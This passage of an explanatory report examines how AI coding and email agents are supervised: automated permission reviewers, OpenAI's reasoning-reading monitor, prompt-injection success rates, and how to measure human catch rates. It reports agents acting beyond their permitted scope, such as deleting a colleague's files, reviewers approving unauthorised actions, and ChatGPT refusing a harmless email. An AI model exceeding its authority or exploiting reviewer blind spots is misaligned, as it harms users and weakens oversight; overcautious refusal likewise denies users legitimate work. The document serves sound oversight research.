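The published percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a lower percentage in auto mode doesn't show that it had fewer harmful sessions overall. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 400 in auto mode. The percentages would then mean about 6 harmful sessions in manual mode and 10 in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the numbers of sessions behind the percentages.

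The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. A fair test would randomly assign a mode to each session of willing users, then check all the sessions, or a random sample, for harm.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without a reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The benefit of a reviewer was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer in Codex.

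### Requests that leave the limits unstated

When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with their benchmark AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on software systems, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up stored files. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves something open, such as which items the agent may touch or how far the effects may spread. An answer key defines what the agent was allowed to change.

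The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the permitted scope (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), partly because 36.8% of all the actions fell into categories that it doesn't send for review. The reviewer also made many errors on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of the wrong ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones.

On these requests, the reviewer blocked wrong actions slightly less often than correct ones, which gives a d′ of about zero, meaning it could not tell the two apart. Anthropic's own figures, a catch rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, would give a d′ of about 3.6.

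Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't see the two results as contradictory. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so each had already stood out as wrong. Many of the wrong actions in AmPermBench look like ordinary work. Anthropic's study of its own misses points to the same weakness. In most of them, the reviewer recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to more than it covered.

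Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the benchmark with newer versions of three coding agents and found why the reviewers failed. During the original tasks, the reviewers missed between 54% and 93% of the wrong actions sent to them. Of the 143 wrong actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't say so, and the reviewer let the agent delete a colleague's.

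The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had each reviewer judge the same actions again:

| Coding agent | Wrong actions missed, original request | Wrong actions missed, limits stated | Correct actions blocked, original request | Correct actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

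The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 wrong actions, and its reviewer was inconsistent. It reviewed the same 24 actions three times with the original requests, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help, and more information helped only when the request stated the limits. Across nine models, giving the reviewer the results of the agent's earlier lookups changed the miss rate from 58% to 62% when the limits were missing, and from 9% to 2% when they were stated. In the email example, a reviewer needs to know both that the user wants to keep official letters and that message 4,812 is one.

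The reviewer still made some errors after recognising that an action lacked authorisation. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions after rating the user's authorisation as low, nearly always citing limited or reversible effects. If a limit matters enough to state, it is safer to enforce it in code than to let a model weigh it against other considerations.

Stating the limits also improved the agents' work. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no wrong actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

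These results show the value of complete instructions, but Yang and colleagues took those instructions from the answer key. Real users have to think of the limits themselves, and the people in Yan's study who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Yang's tasks also came from software operations, but "clear my inbox" leaves out the same kind of information. "Archive newsletters from the past year, delete nothing, and leave anything from a government office" supplies much of it in one sentence.

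### Decisions the user never sees

Even an accurate reviewer takes decisions away from the user. Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or a reviewer that users can barely see into or control. Users can lose control when an agent acts without asking, as Claude did when it created the draft, or when it refuses to act. The researchers also saw ChatGPT refuse to send a harmless email because its wording resembled an attack.

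Claude Code partly addresses this objection by letting users print the reviewer's built-in rules, add their own, and see and retry recently blocked actions. But a list of blocked actions doesn't show which actions the reviewer wrongly approved, and those look like ordinary finished work. An email product could show the user each message sent on the reviewer's approval alone, along with the sentence in the request that the reviewer took as permission. A user who had said only "deal with the landlord" could then see how broadly the agent had interpreted that instruction.

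### OpenAI's precautionary pauses

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a monitor for its Astra models that can stop the whole conversation. The monitor steps in when an agent may have misread its instructions while accessing or transferring sensitive data, or while making destructive changes.

According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning could reveal a misunderstanding that isn't visible in the command alone, but it is the sort of material that Anthropic keeps from its reviewer. The monitor also works asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for a verdict before each action, and an email could be sent before the pause takes effect. The system is therefore better suited to stopping a long run of deletions than to preventing one bad message.

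When a task is paused, the user can open the findings and compare them with what they wanted the agent to do. If they think the agent acted correctly, they can usually let it continue, and the monitor stays on. OpenAI advises users who can't tell to leave the task stopped. In some cases, such as on a phone, the chat ends without a detailed explanation and can't resume. Someone checking an inbox task by phone might find it half done, with no indication of which action caused concern.

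A pause can be a false alarm. Before Astra's release, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards would sometimes stop harmless work and cause more friction than it wanted, Notebookcheck reported. The proportion of false alarms matters because a pause, unlike a routine approval prompt, tells the user that something looked wrong. If most pauses turn out to be false alarms, users will learn to click through them too. OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because the monitor can also miss problems.

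### What a person still adds

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that only the user knows what they want. Even a better model can't work out a limit that the user never stated. If a tenant has decided to stay in their flat but no email says so, a reviewing model has no reason to object to a reply that gives notice. AmPermBench supports this argument, because most of its errors came from missing instructions. But the user's knowledge prevents an error only if they use it, and a person who approves a prompt without reading it adds no more than a model that lacks the information.

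A user's wishes can also change during a task. A tenant might let an agent handle the landlord's messages in March, then want to read every word in May, during an argument about the deposit. Michael and Roesner criticise systems that treat one decision as valid for all future circumstances, and want users to be able to change their rules at any time. That helps users who realise a rule no longer fits, but others may not notice until they see a draft, which is a reason to keep some prompts even when the rules are good.

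"Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the Gusto engineer told Vorwerck. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude acting for him when he communicates with other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks its reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they don't represent users in general. Yet even in that article, two of them have a person check the agent's work before it reaches someone else.

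A person can be responsible for an agent's work without approving every step, just as a manager can be responsible for letters an assistant wrote under clear instructions. Constant approval prompts may even make responsibility less fair, because the company can blame users for approving actions they had no realistic chance to judge.

The reply to the case for constant approval is therefore to save the user's attention for decisions where it can make a difference. Claude Code users, for instance, push back on plans far more often than on single actions. For the inbox and the landlord, the work could be divided like this:

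| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which senders to archive, and what to tell the landlord | The user, in the plan |
| Archiving each newsletter | The reviewer, using the limits in the plan |
| Permanent deletion or a new forwarding rule | A fixed rule blocks it |
| Sending the reply | The user, after the reviewer has checked it |

This leaves the user with two decisions, and the archiving is easy to undo if the reviewer makes a mistake. Nobody has tested such an arrangement in real mailboxes. It assumes that people judge better when asked two questions instead of twenty, but reducing the number of prompts did not improve judgment in Yan's study. The plan must also be detailed enough for the user to spot a mistake, for example "tell the landlord we are leaving in March" rather than "reply to the landlord."

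## Measuring how many errors supervision catches

To find out how many errors users catch, a company has to put known errors in front of them and count how many they stop. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the company picks, how often they appear and what the users know, so it means little without a description of how the test was designed.

### A test, step by step

A company could test the supervised mode of an email agent like this:

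1. Collect errors the agent has really made and turn them into test cases, such as a reply to the wrong Maria, last year's lease as an attachment, or a tax letter among the deleted newsletters. Write down in advance why each one is wrong.
2. Insert them into otherwise correct work about as often as the agent makes them itself, and make sure none can take effect.
3. Recruit people for a study of something broader, such as how much time the agent saves, and explain the full purpose afterwards.
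4. Let each person use the agent until it has become routine, which probably takes weeks.
5. Record which errors people stop, which correct actions they also stop, how long they take to notice, and how much harm the agent would have done by then.

If a study doesn't count false alarms, a person who blocks every request gets a perfect score. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) avoids this problem by having 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, some unsafe and some legitimate. The study also compared four approval screens. Two of them showed the same facts in different arrangements, so any real difference in results between those two would come from the arrangement alone.

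The average time to notice an error leaves out people who never notice it. If five people stop a bad deletion after 20 seconds on average and five others let it finish, the average describes only the first five. It is more honest to report the share of all participants who had reacted after 10 seconds, 30 seconds and so on.

Supervisors catch some errors too late to prevent harm, so the company should also record how many messages had been lost by then and any private information that would have left the mailbox.

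### How the design changes the answer

The choice of errors can affect the measured catch rate more than anything else. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent error in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. In Yan's simulated day, 79% of the people who had to approve every action refused to let the assistant announce their travels publicly, but only 12% refused the call to the airport. A company could raise its measured catch rate considerably by planting more of the obvious errors.

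A company testing its users could also improve its product against only the planted errors. Anthropic guarded against this when it tested its automated reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them, Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. A company testing its users could likewise keep some planted errors from the people who design its approval prompts.

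People usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent, because they have a reason to keep looking. They also catch a larger share in short sessions, which end before approving becomes a habit.

Warning participants has a similar effect. A person whose stated job is to approve or deny requests will read them more closely than someone who just wants to answer an email quickly. Even a consent form can reveal the study's purpose if it mentions "errors made by the agent".

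Unfamiliar tasks probably bias the result the other way. A participant who supervises an invented tenant's mailbox doesn't know when that tenant is moving out. Researchers can supply the date on a briefing sheet, but then they are testing whether people compare a draft with a sheet they wouldn't have at home. Participants also don't risk offending a real landlord. Having participants use their own mailboxes would solve both problems but give them less privacy.

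These biases don't cancel out predictably, so a short test with frequent errors in a stranger's mailbox could overestimate or underestimate how many errors supervision catches.

### How much a small study can show

For a large sample in which each person faces one error, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the catch rate and n is the number of errors shown. Anthropic's participants caught 143 of 1,053 errors, or 13.6%. The margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate for people in those conditions is probably between about 11.5% and 15.7%.

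A study of 12 people gives a much less precise estimate. If six of them caught an error, a version of the formula suited to small samples gives a range of about 25% to 75%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed each of their 12 participants several wrong answers, which narrows the range, but 13 catches out of 24 still gives one at least as wide as 35% to 72%.

The words "at least" matter because several decisions by one person contain less information than the same number of decisions by different people. Somebody who skims the first prompt will probably skim the next. A standard correction is:

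effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Yan's study, the people asked to approve each action made 238 decisions about overreach, seven each. If ρ were 0.3, those would count as 85 independent decisions, and the range around the 59.6% catch rate would widen from 53–66% to 49–70%.

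When errors are as rare as they are in real use, measuring the catch rate precisely takes many tasks. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within five points, a company needs about 384 errors. If it plants one in every hundred tasks, people have to complete 38,400 tasks. Anthropic addressed this by showing many people one error each, which keeps errors rare and makes every decision independent. But a narrow margin of error doesn't remove any of the biases above.

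### What is left after the agent asks

Catch rates become more informative when combined with how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it asks before acting:

mistakes left = mistakes × (1 − prompt recall × catch rate)

OpenAI found that Operator made five serious mistakes in 100 tasks before it had safeguards. The finished agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The table combines these figures with different catch rates.

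| Catch rate | Source of the catch rate | Serious mistakes left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect users | 0.4 | 92% |
| 59.6% | Yan's simulated day | 2.3 | 55% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's paid testers | 4.4 | 13% |

This calculation is illustrative because its inputs come from different tasks. The mistake rate comes from 100 consumer requests, the recall from a separate set of 607 tasks, and the two human catch rates from a scripted day and a coding environment. The true rate of serious mistakes could also be anywhere from 2 to 11 per 100 tasks, so the middle row could be anywhere from about 1 to 5.

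The formula also assumes that the agent is as likely to ask before a mistake as before a correct action, which may not be true when the agent has misunderstood the request.

### OpenAI's 90% figure

OpenAI estimated in the Operator system card that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but gave no basis for the estimate. On the assumptions above, a cut that large would leave 0.5 serious mistakes per 100 tasks and require a catch rate of nearly 98%.

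OpenAI may have counted a mistake as averted whenever the agent asked for confirmation, which could explain the 90% figure. The 92% recall is close enough to make this plausible, though nothing in the card confirms it. Recall measures only whether the agent asks, not whether the user then reads the address line. The card itself describes a confirmation more modestly, as giving the user "a chance to intervene".

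OpenAI may instead have weighted mistakes by severity, since "risk" can mean expected harm rather than the number of mistakes. If one kind of mistake caused most of the harm and users nearly always caught it, harm could fall by more than the number of mistakes did. That would be a reasonable method, but nobody could check it unless OpenAI published the weights and the catch rate.

Of the five serious mistakes, the misaddressed email and the wrong food order clearly fall under the actions for which OpenAI wanted confirmation. It's unclear whether the two bulk removals of labels and the misdated medication reminder do too, because the card doesn't list all 20 categories in its policy. If they don't, even users who caught every error when asked to confirm could prevent only 1.84 of the five mistakes on average (2 × 0.92), a reduction of 37%.

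OpenAI could have measured how many mistakes users catch by giving people the same kinds of task with confirmations on, not telling them about the mistakes, and counting how many mistakes went through. Without such a test, the 90% is best read as an estimate of what confirmations could achieve with very attentive users.

### Fake threats at the airport

A single trial can't show whether users become less careful after a year or whether a redesigned prompt has made things worse. Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs are too rare for anyone to calculate how many a screener misses.

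Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the image again with the added threat removed; otherwise, staff search the bag. TSA, the US agency responsible for airport screening, says in *Threat Image Projection* that the tests keep officers attentive and help the agency evaluate and train them.

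*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a projected threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, and screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners who did well on projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so performance on projected threats is some evidence of how well a screener detects real ones.

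But they caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled ones, probably because many projected images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, including some that showed a gun where no attacker would leave it. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it placed the threat inside a bag.

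Planted email errors could be just as easy to recognise. Any user would notice a draft that offers the landlord ten times the rent, but that would be little evidence that they would also notice a wrong month. The software could produce more realistic errors by changing one detail in a message the agent wrote.

Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. As average scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart, the number needed grew to 189. An email user who saw one planted error a week would take about two years to reach 100. A company could therefore measure its users as a group, but it would have little basis for calling any one of them careless. In *Using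 Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) also recommended pooling the data and using a large, representative collection of threats.

### Tests that change what they measure

Planted errors can make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search a screen for letters that rarely appeared, and added trials that contained a target. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. The added trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and immediate feedback improved accuracy further.

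The benefit was narrow, however. When students searched for both T and O but the added trials always contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. In a later experiment, four-fifths of the added trials showed one letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often.

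If an email product planted only misaddressed messages, its users would probably learn to check the address line but get no better at spotting an unwanted forwarding rule. The measured catch rate would also be higher than in an identical product without tests, because the tests would make users more alert to wrong addresses.

The effect on false alarms is less clear. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but their students hardly ever raised false alarms because the letters were so easy to tell apart. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier found an increase with bursts of frequent targets. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which screeners had rejected correctly, for example for containing too much liquid.

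Even a small increase in the share of correct emails that users block could outweigh the benefit of planting errors. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 correct emails and 10 wrong ones in a year. If planted errors raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the user would stop one more wrong email. If they also raised the share of correct emails the user blocks from 3% to 6%, the user would hold up 30 more correct ones. Holding up 30 correct emails may be worthwhile to stop one that contains a bank statement, but not to stop one that contains a typo.

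Trust is a bigger obstacle to these tests in email than in airport screening. Screeners know that tests are part of the job, but someone who uses an agent to save time may resent being shown deliberate mistakes. The tests also make the agent look less reliable than it is. Worse, a user might assume a strange draft is another test and approve it to get it out of the way.

Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where a screener may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has not projected a threat. They give this as one reason projected threats can't replace covert tests, which also cover hand searches. An email company could run a similar covert test by sending a harmless prompt injection to the mailbox of someone who had agreed to take part. This would test the agent, the approval prompt and the user together.

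If a company does plant errors, it should get users' permission first, block the planted action even if they approve it, and tell them about the test immediately afterwards. Without that prompt explanation, a tenant who reads "March" in a planted draft might later remember March as the real moving date. The company would also have to protect the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and few employees would want their manager to see how many planted emails they had approved.

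### The missing figure for watch mode

A limited search of the web and research preprints found no published catch rate for watch mode or for people supervising an email agent live.

The closest evidence is a study by Tang and colleagues, in which 22 people watched recordings of Operator on manipulative websites. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation, which makes the result more realistic. But every site contained a manipulation, and skipping a task counted as avoiding the manipulation, so a participant who skipped every task would have appeared perfectly vigilant. The sessions also took place over Zoom, so participants had little opportunity to stop watching, the behavior that watch mode was supposed to prevent.

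Other studies come closer to email or to live control, but they weren't designed to measure how many errors people catch. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw, which can send emails, in sessions of about 45 minutes. It examined when people prefer to keep control, and whether their dissatisfaction comes from wrong output or from an agent that exceeds its authority. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* found four styles of working with an agent, ranging from staying hands-off to taking over. Some users intervened because the agent couldn't handle a complicated website, not because they had caught an error.

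A trial that supplied the missing figure would need people using an agent in their own mailboxes for about eight weeks. It could assign them at random to three groups:

- One group uses watch mode, and the agent pauses when they leave.
- Another sees the same live view, but the agent keeps working when they leave.
- The third doesn't have to watch and receives approval prompts before consequential actions.

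Comparing the watch mode group with the group whose agent keeps working would show what the pause adds. With about 390 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%. The three groups would need roughly 1,170 people in total, not many more than Anthropic hired.

Each person would see one planted error, in the first, fourth or eighth week. Researchers could then compare the weeks to see whether attention fades, while keeping errors rare for each person. The errors should include a misaddressed email, a false statement in a reply, a deletion that removes too much, and an account number typed into a form on another site. The trial's software would hold every change for a few minutes before applying it to the real account, and would discard the planted ones.

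For each error, the researchers would record whether the user was on the page, whether the user stopped the agent before it finished, and how far the agent had got. This would separate people who had left from people who were present but missed the error. The researchers would also record how many correct actions each group interrupted and how long each group spent supervising, because a mode that catches slightly more errors may not be worth an hour of watching every week.

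The result would still be biased, because people who give researchers access to their mailboxes are probably less worried about privacy than most, and they might also watch an agent less closely.
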